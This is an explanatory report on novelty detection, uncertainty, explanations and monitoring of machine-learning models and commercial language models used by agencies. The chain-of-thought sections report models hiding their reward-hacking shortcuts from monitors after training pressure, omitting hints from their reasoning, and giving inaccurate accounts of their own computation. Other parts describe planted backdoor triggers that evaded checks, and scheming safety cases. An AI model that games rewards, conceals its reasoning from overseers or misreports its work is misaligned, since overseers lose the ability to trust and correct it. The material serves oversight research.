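Their doubts about generative models don't hold everywhere either. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a generative detector separated altered recordings of brain activity from ordinary ones much better than the top probability did. The monitored network's performance dropped almost to chance on the altered recordings, so the warnings would have been valuable.

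Balachandran shows that a badly built test can make a detector's failure look worse than it is, but otherwise largely agrees with Li and colleagues. In 19 correctly built settings, a classifier with access to examples of the novel data scored between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it.

As the critique argues, nothing in the design of these detectors ensures that they will notice a new class. A score that measures something slightly different can still be useful, as the 99 percent detection rate on iNaturalist's plants shows, but an agency can't assume that the same score will work on novelties it has never tested. It can reduce this uncertainty by listing the changes it most expects, such as a new sensor, a new type of shielding or a new production process, and measuring the detection rate for each.

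### Novel inputs and wrong answers

A perfect novelty detector would still miss a model's errors on familiar kinds of input. The standard ResNet-50, for example, misclassifies about 24 percent of ordinary ImageNet test images, and the detector would flag none of them. Some of these errors come from the gaps in learning that Hodge and colleagues describe.

A model can easily make more errors on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the model is wrong on 1 percent of the 99,900 familiar inputs, or 999, and on 80 of the 100 unfamiliar ones. A detector that caught every unfamiliar input with no false alarms would still expose only about 7 percent of the errors.

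A model can also classify an unusual input correctly. Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes to the ordinary test data. A good system should still recognise a blurred dog as a dog, but many detectors treated such images as unfamiliar. For the top probability, AUROC on near images fell from 0.76 to 0.61. The added images were riskier, since ResNet-50's accuracy was 54 percent on the enlarged set, down from 76 percent on the original images. However, rejecting every added image would have discarded many correct answers.

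Novelty and error are more closely linked in some tasks than in others. In *MOOD*, detectors did better where the model's predictions had deteriorated more, so a high score gave some indication of error. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) tested a question-answering system that looks up documents before it responds. The system's answers to unfamiliar questions were less relevant to what the user had asked, but not significantly less correct.

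An agency can measure separately how well a detector identifies unfamiliar inputs and how well it identifies wrong answers. Krumpl and colleagues calculate three AUROCs: one for telling unfamiliar inputs from ordinary ones the model classified correctly, one for telling them from ordinary ones it got wrong, and one for telling correct answers from wrong ones on ordinary inputs. A detector that only picks up when the model is likely to be wrong may do well on the first and third but poorly on the second. It may still be the more useful detector if the agency mainly wants to catch wrong answers.

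None of these scores can detect false information that looks ordinary. If a smuggler copies the description, weight and value of a common cargo onto a customs form, the form will closely resemble thousands of honest ones in the training data. An honest importer with a rare cargo would get a higher novelty score, because the detector compares the form with earlier forms and has no information about what is in the container.

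Outdated records cause the same problem even when nobody intends to deceive. A patient's file may list a medicine that the doctor stopped last month. The list is typical, and a model may handle it as its developers intended, but the advice may still be wrong for the patient. To catch such cases, the agency has to check the record against something outside it, such as the date of the last update, a second database or the weight of the container on a scale.

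## Using explanations, uncertainty and warnings together

A novelty detector misses errors on familiar inputs, but an estimate of the model's uncertainty can flag some of them. Uncertainty estimates also have a weakness, because most methods fit them to the same data as the model. *Preliminary Results for Using Uncertainty and Out-of-distribution Detection to Identify Unreliable Predictions* (Doak and Darling, 2022), a short Sandia report, therefore proposes using both checks at once.

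### Certain or uncertain, familiar or unfamiliar

Many uncertainty methods retrain a model several times on slightly different samples and measure how much the versions' predictions differ. Suppose a model has one input, x, and each version gives the probability of one class as 1/(1 + exp(−2(x − b))), where b is its boundary between the classes. Three versions put b at −0.2, 0 and 0.2. At x = 0 their probabilities are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, so the measured uncertainty is high. At x = 10 all three probabilities are almost exactly 1 because the versions share a formula, so the measured uncertainty is close to zero even if no training example had an x above 3.

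Doak and Darling showed the effect with three overlapping clouds of points on a plane. They trained a classifier on two of the clouds and left out the third to stand for an unknown class. Their uncertainty score was high near the boundary between the two known classes but low where training points were sparse. The local outlier factor, a detector that compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbours, could flag points in the sparse areas.

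Combining the two checks gives four cells. Doak and Darling define the cells but do not prescribe a response to each. The responses below would be reasonable for the uranium detector described earlier.

| | Model certain | Model uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Use the output, and keep checking a sample of results | Take a longer recording or ask an analyst |
| Unfamiliar input | Disregard the output and find out what is new | Disregard the output, inspect the container and label the recording for later training |

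The most dangerous input is an unfamiliar one that the model classifies with high confidence, because nothing in the output signals a problem. More training examples could help with unfamiliar inputs, but where familiar classes really overlap, the agency needs a better sensor.

The evidence for this scheme is a toy example with two input features, and Doak and Darling did not count how many wrong predictions the combination caught. Because the classes overlap, a point from the unknown class can also land among points from the known classes, where both checks would pass it.

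### Rejecting a reactor model's predictions

*Model Agnostic Reliability Quantification of Machine Learning Models* (Chen, Dinh and Bao, 2023) tests an accept-or-reject rule on simulated accidents at Experimental Breeder Reactor-II, a US reactor cooled by liquid sodium. In each simulation, one of two coolant pumps loses speed. A neural network uses the coolant flow and the temperature above the core to estimate the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel, which operators generally cannot measure.

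Their method, LADDR, gives each prediction a relative reliability that decays with its distance D from the nearest training example:

reliability = exp(−2D)

Developers set the scale of D by choosing, for each variable, a radius at which reliability falls to 20 percent. With one variable, reliability at distance d is 0.2^(d/r), where r is the radius. If the radius is 0.18, reliability is 100 percent at the training example, about 45 percent at a distance of 0.09 and 20 percent at 0.18. These percentages depend on the chosen radius, so they are not probabilities of being right. Chen and colleagues accepted predictions that scored at least 50 percent, a cut-off they call arbitrary. With a radius of 0.18, an input would have to lie within about 0.08 of a training example for its prediction to be accepted.

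LADDR calculates distance from the fuel temperature as well as the two inputs, so a prediction that conflicts with nearby training examples scores low even if its inputs are familiar. Unlike an ordinary novelty detector, LADDR therefore partly checks the prediction itself.

Two measures describe the cost of each kind of mistake:

degradation = correct outputs rejected / all correct outputs

peril = wrong outputs accepted / all accepted outputs

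A prediction counted as correct if it was within 10°C of the simulated temperature. On the training data, the best radius for the fuel temperature depended on which mistake the team wanted to avoid.

| Aim | Radius for fuel temperature (normalised) | Peril | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest peril | 0.032 | 0% | 10.5% |
| Fewest mistakes of both kinds | 0.036 | 2.7% | 7.9% |
| Lowest degradation | 0.057 | 11.6% | 0% |

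The team then tested LADDR on new data from both milder and severe failures. The network had trained on a tenth of the data from the milder failures, in which the pump kept at least 51.6 percent of its speed. Its training included no severe failures, in which the speed fell to 38.7 percent or less.

| | Milder failures | Severe failures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 13,825 | 6,865 |
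| Correct predictions rejected | 931 | 3,783 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 635 | 400 |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 4,084 | 3,487 |
| Peril | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| Degradation | 6.3% | 35.5% |

Without the filter, 24 percent of the predictions for milder failures and 27 percent of those for severe ones would have been wrong. LADDR rejected almost 90 percent of these errors in both cases. But for severe failures it rejected half of all predictions, and more than half of those were correct. Operators would lose the temperature estimate most often in the worst accidents, so they would need a fallback that works without it for long periods.

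Chen and colleagues deliberately made the network inaccurate, which makes LADDR look more useful than it would be with a good model. If a network were right 99 percent of the time, and LADDR rejected the same shares of right and wrong predictions as in the milder failures, about 88 percent of the rejected predictions would be correct. The test also used only three variables, and distances to training examples become less informative with many more.

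### Explaining why an input was flagged

An analyst who receives a warning learns that an input is unusual, but usually not why. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) uses the same calculation for the warning and the reason. For each input, the software finds the nearest training example in every class except the one the model chose, and averages the distances. It treats a short average distance as a sign that the input is unusual, on the theory that models place unfamiliar inputs near the boundaries between classes.

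On a set of 200 ImageNet classes, this detector had an average AUROC of 0.93. It missed 34 percent of unfamiliar images when set to accept 95 percent of ordinary ones. Like SAGE's boundary measure, it might accept unfamiliar inputs as ordinary if they are far from any boundary.

The nearest examples also serve as the explanation. In one case, a network trained on the digits 0 to 5 classified an 8 as a 3. The display showed the most similar examples of 3s and of other digits. The 8 was closer to the 2s than to the 3s but did not look much like either, so a viewer could conclude that it was something new. A close match to another known digit would instead have suggested an ambiguous case.

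A display like this might help the yellowcake investigators, who would need to tell a new production process from a different microscope. However, Stoica and colleagues present only case studies, so their claim that the explanations reduce over-reliance is untested. The display also leaves viewers to guess why two images count as similar, as prototype networks do.

Explanations can themselves provide a warning. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a model that adds two inputs. In training, the first input ranged from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 2. In use, the ranges swap. The distribution of predictions stays the same, so a monitor that checks only predictions does not detect the swap, but the contribution of each input has changed.

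A monitor that checks the inputs would also detect the swap, but it would raise an alarm even when the only input that changed was one the model ignores. Monitoring attributions could avoid some of these needless alarms. Hodge and colleagues describe a similar need in robotics, where a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings should not stop because a ceiling is black.

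### Explanations on unfamiliar data

Inputs that make a model less accurate can also make its explanations less accurate. *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) tested this with wildlife photographs from cameras at four sites. The fidelity of a network's Grad-CAM heat maps fell from 0.778 to 0.584 at a site absent from its training data. Two training methods designed to cope with new sites did not prevent a decline.

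Some maps highlighted tree branches even though the network had named the animal correctly. Such a map may still accurately show what the network relied on, so the fall in measured fidelity is better evidence than these maps that the explanations had become worse. Training a network to give consistent explanations across sites also raised its accuracy at unfamiliar sites from 46.1 to 53.0 percent.

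An explanation can also remain faithful while the model becomes less reliable. *"Faithful to What?"* (2025) trained a network on Californian housing data from the middle 80 percent of incomes and approximated it with a linear model. The approximation's fidelity fell to 0.289 for the lowest-income tenth of homes. It held up for the highest-income tenth, although the relationship between the network's predictions and the true values had changed there too.

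Slower changes have smaller effects. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) tested an unchanged fraud detector on four successive periods of card transactions. For each transaction, the test replaced the explanation's five top-ranked features with typical values and measured how much the detector's score moved. The score moved 9.1 percent less in the last period than in the first.

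Some of that decline may not reflect a loss of fidelity, because the explanations also spread importance across more features over time. If that wider spread was accurate, any five features would matter less, and even a perfect explanation would score lower on this test.

Ozechi also retrained the detector on newer transactions. Explanations from the original detector then had only 72 to 77 percent of the effect of fresh ones, so agencies should generate new explanations after each update. The study covers one dataset, one type of detector and one explanation method.

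Researchers often explain a language model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the model's internal activity into simpler patterns. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* that unfamiliar text shifts this activity towards patterns that the second network captures poorly. They adjusted the second network using about 2,000 unlabelled activity samples from the new text. On prompts designed to cause false answers, this raised a measure of fidelity from 1.13 to 1.30 for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but only from 0.789 to 0.794 for the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

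An OOD warning should therefore make users doubt the explanation as well as the output. The flagged inputs can also provide samples for this kind of correction.

### Can tests of predictions replace checks on the model?

In August 2026, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, offered a proof that testing a model's predictions is not enough. It compares two models that differ only in their use of an input that is always zero in the test data. A simple version is

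f = 2a + 3b

f′ = 2a + 3b + 8v

While v is zero, both models give the same outputs, so accuracy and every other measure based on those outputs are identical. If v becomes 1 in use, f′ may start making mistakes. In the paper's numerical example, the reliable model was then right 82 percent of the time and the compromised model 41 percent.

The proof is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. Shakhovska and colleagues define fidelity as how closely a model's sensitivity to each input matches a trusted reference, so an explanation that correctly reported the weight of 8 on v would count as a loss of fidelity. Many common explanations would also miss v. Because v never varies in the test data, its Shapley value is 8 × (0 − 0) = 0, and integrated gradients from a baseline of zero also give 0. The proof therefore supports inspecting the model's weights or gradients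 rather than a chart of SHAP values.

The theorem also covers only outputs for ordinary test data. An evaluator who can query the model could set v to 1 and see the output change by 8, without access to the weights. This test is practical for a table with a few named inputs, but not when the trigger could be any phrase in any language. An OOD detector might also flag the first input with v = 1. Shakhovska and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover monitors that examine inputs during operation.

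Researchers tested the idea on a model that predicts which Telegram messages people will forward widely. They planted a rare cue in some of the widely forwarded training messages, then added the same cue to other messages. At the highest level of planting, the model wrongly predicted that 88 percent of those messages would spread widely, compared with 28 percent when the training data had no planted cue. Even so, accuracy on validation data improved.

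The score on the paper's explanation check rose from 0.10 to 0.18, still below the paper's limit of 0.20, so the poisoned model would have passed. The check also missed a trigger phrase in a small language model, although the attack succeeded at least 99 percent of the time at the higher poisoning doses. None of the texts used for the check contained the phrase.

The experiments better support the more modest claim that the two kinds of check detect different problems. Measures based on predictions got worse as the messages changed over time, while the explanation check got worse when the model had few training examples. On Reddit posts about climate, the two together accounted for 67 percent of the variation in the model's error, compared with 57 percent without the explanation check. But the explanation check needs a trusted reference, which here came from a model with plenty of data. An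 agency with only a few examples would not have one.

### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with documented evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. Hodge and colleagues describe how OOD detection can contribute to one at each stage of a system's life:

- Design: Engineers work out how the model could contribute to an accident and set requirements to prevent it. A requirement for the detector should be measurable, such as catching 95 percent of a listed kind of novel input while flagging at most 1 percent of ordinary ones. Engineers also need to decide how the system will respond to a warning, since this affects the whole design.
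- Data: Detection methods can help find gaps in coverage, mislabelled examples and examples that do not belong. Labels matter to the detector too. In a comparison of 20 detection methods, unreliable labels made detection worse.
- Testing: People who did not build the model test it, and the detector's performance can be one of the conditions for release. If they find poorly covered conditions, developers can collect more data or narrow the operating domain.
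- Operation: Monitoring has to cover both sudden and gradual change. The lights in a warehouse can fail in a second, while the crops around a farm robot change over weeks. US civilian agencies already have to monitor high-impact uses, but a safety case also needs updating when monitoring contradicts its assumptions.

Explanations can support the claim that a model relies on sensible features, but only for the model version and conditions in which the explanations were tested.

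An out-of-distribution detector built into the model is efficient, but a fault in the model may also disable the warning. A separate detector requires extra computation but strengthens the argument for trusting the model because its evidence is more independent.

Hodge and colleagues warn against treating a detector's score as a measure of safety. A system that makes 1,000 decisions an hour and gets 99 percent right still makes ten mistakes an hour. The safety case therefore has to show how each missed warning and false alarm would affect the whole system. A false alarm that stops a conveyor belt wastes a few minutes, but one that stops a car on a motorway could cause a crash.

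### What should follow a warning

If a person has no time to act, the system needs an automatic fallback, such as slowing down or handing control to a simpler program. Engineers have to show that detection and fallback together finish before harm occurs. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer give the longest time it could take.

Shakhovska and colleagues suggest falling back in steps, from the full model to a smaller one, then to a readable model and finally to fixed rules. Developers should test each step on the kinds of input that would trigger it, because a simpler model trained on the same data may make the same mistakes.

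Another sensor or data source may be a better fallback. In one experiment, a system combined the text of Reddit posts with data about the people who wrote them, and researchers then degraded the text. Weighting each source by confidence alone gave an error rate of 45 percent, the same as a plain average, because the text model's confidence stayed high. Taking novelty into account as well reduced the error rate to 31 percent.

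When there is more time, the system can withhold its answer and refer the case to a person. On the Telegram data, answering only the 70 percent of messages with the lowest estimated risk cut the error rate from 29 to 23 percent. These figures imply that the model would have been wrong on about 43 percent of the other messages, so reviewers would also spend time on many correct answers. An agency needs enough reviewers to handle a surge, because a change in conditions can set off many warnings at once. LADDR rejected 26 percent of predictions in the milder pump failures and 50 percent in the severe ones.

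Shakhovska and colleagues also re-analysed satellite radar data on 17 bridges near Kyiv. A simple rule classed ten of them as damaged, but for two of the ten the data from before the fighting were unreliable. An engineer would inspect those two before anyone added them to the repair list. This example shows how referral works, but the paper does not report whether inspections confirmed the damage, so we cannot use it to estimate how often referral prevents a mistake.

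Retraining suits lasting changes, such as a new scanner or a new type of cargo. Someone must first determine the right answers for the flagged inputs. An agency facing an adversary should also check where those inputs came from, because the adversary could plant a misleading cue in data it expects the agency to retrain on.

The agency then has to refit the detector, reset its threshold, generate new explanations and update the safety case. Shakhovska and colleagues would keep the system in its fallback state until both its predictions and its explanations pass their checks again.

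## Language models whose training data are unknown to the user

Most of the checks described so far assume that the agency has the model, its training data or both. An agency that buys access to a general language model, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, usually has neither. The supplier keeps the training data private and may replace the model with a new version. Users can ask anything, and the output is free text or a chain of actions, such as searching a database and then sending an email, so there is no fixed list of answers to score.

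### Government use in late 2026

Pentagon staff use commercial language models through a portal called GenAI.mil. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) put the number of users at 1.5 million in June. By September the portal had more than 2 million users in one week, according to a senior official cited in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there on 31 August, as reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Both are cleared for sensitive unclassified work, and *US Department Of War Deploys ChatGPT Mil, Grok For Government On GenAI.mil* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists planning, logistics and mission operations among their uses.

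Agencies can also use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models through a version of ChatGPT authorised under FedRAMP, the US programme that assesses the security of cloud services. That authorisation does not show that a model's answers are right or that it will follow instructions. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, notes that one of the company's advanced models had played a part in an autonomous digital attack weeks earlier.

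Errors can matter even in office work. Hale describes officials using GenAI.mil to produce reports to Congress. If a report contains 100 factual claims, each with a 99 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

The stakes are higher in nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, held a workshop on AI in January 2025. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, says AI already helps staff find and prioritise open-source information and review surveillance footage. But AI is not allowed to replace analysts and inspectors, or to recommend the conclusions the IAEA draws about a country. This rule limits the harm a wrong answer can do, though an analyst may still reach the wrong conclusion if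 a model's summary omits a crucial purchase record.

### What can still count as unfamiliar

A customer that has not seen a model's training data cannot tell whether an input is unlike that data. The customer can compare the input with its own test cases and with any data it used for fine-tuning.

Suppose a customs agency tests a model on 2,000 cargo descriptions in English and then receives one in Korean. A score based on distance from the tested descriptions would flag the new one. The warning means the agency's test results do not cover this input. The model may still handle it well, since its training data probably included a lot of Korean.

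Unknown training data also make a good test score harder to interpret. If the agency takes its questions from published reports, the model may have learned the answers from them. Developers who own their data can hold some of it back for testing, but the agency has to write new questions, keep them private, and base some of them on events after the model's release.

An agency that fine-tunes a language model knows at least the data it used for fine-tuning. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory took RoBERTa, a small language model, trained it further on research abstracts held by the US Department of Energy, and then fine-tuned the result, NukeLM, to sort abstracts into 60 disciplines. The laboratory could therefore flag a patent or a news article as unlike the abstracts, even if RoBERTa's original training data included similar texts.

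A laboratory that controls the model can also change how the model expresses uncertainty. Anderson and colleagues compare three methods with almost the same calibration error, a measure of how far stated confidence differs from actual accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | Coverage | Sampling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief matching | 68.3% | 70.4% | 2.5 minutes |
| Hierarchical correlated belief matching | 67.3% | 79.5% | 1.5 minutes |
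| Dropout | 68.7% | 83.3% | 217 minutes |

Coverage is how often the model's set of plausible disciplines includes the right one. Dropout, which repeats the calculation with random parts of the network switched off, had the best coverage but took almost 150 times as long as the hierarchical method. A customer of a closed service can't apply any of these methods to the model itself.

A chain of actions can be unfamiliar even if each step is routine. In tests, a model may have searched personnel records and sent emails many times but never emailed the search results to an outside address. The agency therefore needs to record which combinations of tools its tests covered.

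Many agencies use retrieval-augmented generation to connect a language model to their own documents. The software searches for relevant passages, and the model answers from them with references that an analyst can open. A search that finds nothing relevant is also a crude novelty warning. The IAEA report cautions that "Knowing When You Don't Know" remains a general problem for such systems.

### Agreement between repeated answers

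If a model has no firm basis for an answer, it will often give a different one when the software repeats the question. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of the answers varies. *HalluScan* (2026) calculates it as follows:

1. The software asks the model the same question K times, with random variation turned on.
2. A second language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
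3. The share of answers in group k is pₖ = |Cₖ| / K, where |Cₖ| is the number of answers in the group.
4. The semantic entropy is H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

Suppose an analyst asks a language model ten times when a reactor first operated. Eight answers give 1967, in various wordings, and two give 1969. The entropy over the years given is −(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.50. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and log 10 = 2.30 if all ten differed. A measure based on exact wording would count differently worded answers of 1967 as disagreement.

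The grouping step can separate answers that agree. "March 1967" implies "1967", but "1967" does not imply "March 1967", so a strict judge would put them in different groups. The choice of judge may also affect the score. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting hallucinations, had to replace the usual judge because that judge did not run on the benchmark's software.

*OpenHalDet* also weights each answer by its probability under the model, which a customer can do only if the supplier provides those probabilities. Counting answers requires only their text. Another option, which needs less computation, is to run a single answer through a separate open model and measure that model's uncertainty about the words. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this uncertainty may differ from that of the model that wrote the answer.

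Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of model and task. Its average AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without accounting for meaning.

Semantic entropy cannot detect consistent errors. If a model learned an outdated date, all ten answers may repeat it, giving an entropy of 0. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy as detecting only the hallucinations called confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next.

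Long answers need a different version of the entropy score, because one paragraph can mix true and false claims. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) tests one claim at a time. It sorts 25 further answers to the same prompt by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, then calculates the entropy across the three groups. The entropy is 0 whether all 25 answers support the claim or all 25 contradict it, so an analyst should also see how many support it.

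An agency can measure how consistently a model chooses an action by asking it for ten plans and comparing them before allowing any action, since an action such as deleting a file can't be repeated as a test. Even if all ten plans agree, the shared plan may still be bad.

### Classifiers on internal activations

Ten answers cost about ten times as much as one. A probe avoids this by estimating the chance of an error from the numbers inside the model, its activations, while it writes a single answer. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) includes one among the methods it compares. A common form is

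p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the list of activations. Training on answers that people have labelled right or wrong sets the weights w and the constant b. If w · h + b is 2, the estimated chance of an error is 88 percent, and if it is −1, the estimate is 27 percent.

Probes work because activations can contain information that the answer lacks. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* cites some evidence that models internally represent whether a question is answerable, even when they invent an answer. Developers can also train a probe to predict semantic entropy, which lets them estimate from one answer how much the meaning would vary across ten.

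In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers. On Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, their probe had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy.

A probe is also a learned model with its own training distribution. One trained on encyclopaedia questions may fail on customs forms, so the agency has to test it on the agency's own work. If the agency chose the probe's training examples, it can also check whether a new question resembles them. But a probe needs the language model's activations, which an agency can get by running an open model on its own computers. With a closed model, the supplier would have to run the probe and pass on the score.

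### The reasoning a model writes before it answers

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model solves harder problems by writing down intermediate results and using them as input for the next step. This text, called a chain of thought, can be better evidence of how the model reached an answer than an account written afterwards, because later steps depend on it.

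A language model's reasoning can be valuable to overseers. In tests on coding tasks, a second model that read this reasoning detected cheating much better than one that saw only the actions and outputs.

A model's written reasoning can also omit things that influenced its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. The hint appeared in the reasoning in 25 percent of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek R1. These figures may not apply to newer models, but an agency can run the same test on them with ordinary access if the supplier displays the full reasoning.

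Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts are ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

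Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. A monitor that counted those words would have shown an improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. If the signs in the solutions track the true number of shortcuts, the number not mentioned in the reasoning roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

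Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although the affected run was small and no production model came from it. A customer cannot see whether similar pressure affected the model it is buying, so it should ask the supplier.

OpenAI expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models become more capable. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports on how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Both are imperfect indicators of whether a monitor would catch a problem. Better text prediction and some design changes make models better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement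 learning, which rewards successful outputs, and training on text from other models can give them more control over what their reasoning contains.

A supplier may sell a model without having measured these properties. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model, but nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark for measuring it did not exist yet.

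In September 2026, safety researchers were alarmed by reports that OpenAI's Astra model used "recurrent depth", a design that lets a model do more computation before it writes anything. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company was committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable. A customer can't tell from that commitment how much of a particular answer came from unwritten computation.

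The UK's AI Security Institute tests new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. An agency that relies on a model's written reasoning should therefore repeat its tests with every new version.

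### Accounts given afterwards

An official can also ask a model why it gave an answer. The reply is new text, and the process that produces it may differ from the one that produced the answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its own arithmetic with its internal computation. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the approximate size of the sum and another computed the last digit, 5. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its reply described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1, which was not the method it had used.

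A more systematic test is to plant a known state inside a model and ask the model about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) inserted the activation pattern for a concept and asked the model whether it detected anything. Even with the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded only about 20 percent of the time.

An agency can treat the explanation a model gives after its answer as a hypothesis and test it. If a model says that an applicant's nationality did not affect its advice, the agency can change the nationality and run the case again. It needs to run both versions several times because the answers also vary by chance. It could calculate Shapley values for the passages of a document in the same way, though this would take far more runs.

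### Analysis of the model's internals

A single number inside a language model usually contributes to many unrelated ideas. The sparse autoencoders mentioned earlier try to separate them by approximating the activations h as a weighted sum of fixed patterns dᵢ:

ĥ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where the weights fᵢ cannot be negative. The first term penalises a poor approximation. The second keeps most of the weights at or near zero, so that only a few patterns, called features, are active at once. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a name, such as "Texas". The name is their interpretation, and it may be too broad or simply wrong.

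Researchers can test how much the approximation leaves out by replacing h with ĥ in the model. When Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features therefore missed a good deal of what the model used. Unfamiliar text can make the approximation worse, as the earlier tests on GPT-2 and Llama showed.

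Circuit tracing goes further and maps how features influence one another as the model produces an output. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their map showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which contributed to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible diagram, because the map correctly predicted the effect of a change.

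However, the method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then its maps covered only part of the computation. The method also requires the model's weights. An agency could commission such work on an open model, but for a closed one it would have to rely on the supplier's analysis or an outside evaluator with special access.

### Which parts of the credibility approach carry over

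Sandia's six elements, described earlier for learned models in science and engineering, fit a bought language model unevenly.

| Element | What the agency can still do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Data representation | Document its test cases and fine-tuning data | Inspect the original training data |
| Domain awareness | Test answers against known facts and physical laws | Show that the model will always respect them |
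| Code correctness | Check its own search tools, permissions and other software | Check the supplier's training software |
| Solution explainability | Test accounts by changing the input | Assume that written reasoning is complete |
| Validation | Test on private, realistic cases, and repeat after each update | Treat public benchmarks as held-out data |
| Uncertainty quantification | Measure agreement between answers | Detect consistent errors from agreement alone |

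The principle of matching the evidence to the stakes still applies. A wrong first draft takes an editor some time to fix, but a wrong action in a live computer network may be impossible to reverse. Because a customer can establish so little about the model's internals, more of the evidence has to come from the system around it. For example, an agency can give the software read-only access to a database and confirm by ordinary testing that it cannot delete a record, whatever text the model produces.

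Monitoring also matters more when a model can act. Taylor and colleagues describe monitors, often language models themselves, that review an agent's actions and reasoning and block harmful steps. As with any detector, the agency has to measure how often its monitor misses a planted error and how often it blocks legitimate work. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

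Independent review can also be used for these models if the supplier shares enough information. Barrett (2026) describes an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case that argued a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against its developers' wishes. The reviewers applied Assurance 2.0, an existing method for examining safety arguments. They thought such reviews give decision makers a basis for trust beyond the developer's self-assessment.

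For some tasks, an agency can avoid the problem by not using a general language model. The IAEA workshop suggested considering smaller, more transparent models for finding information and classifying text, and noted that they sometimes perform better. An agency that trains its own classifier to sort trade records knows what the training data contained, so it can use an ordinary novelty detector and investigate errors by looking at the training examples that contributed to them.
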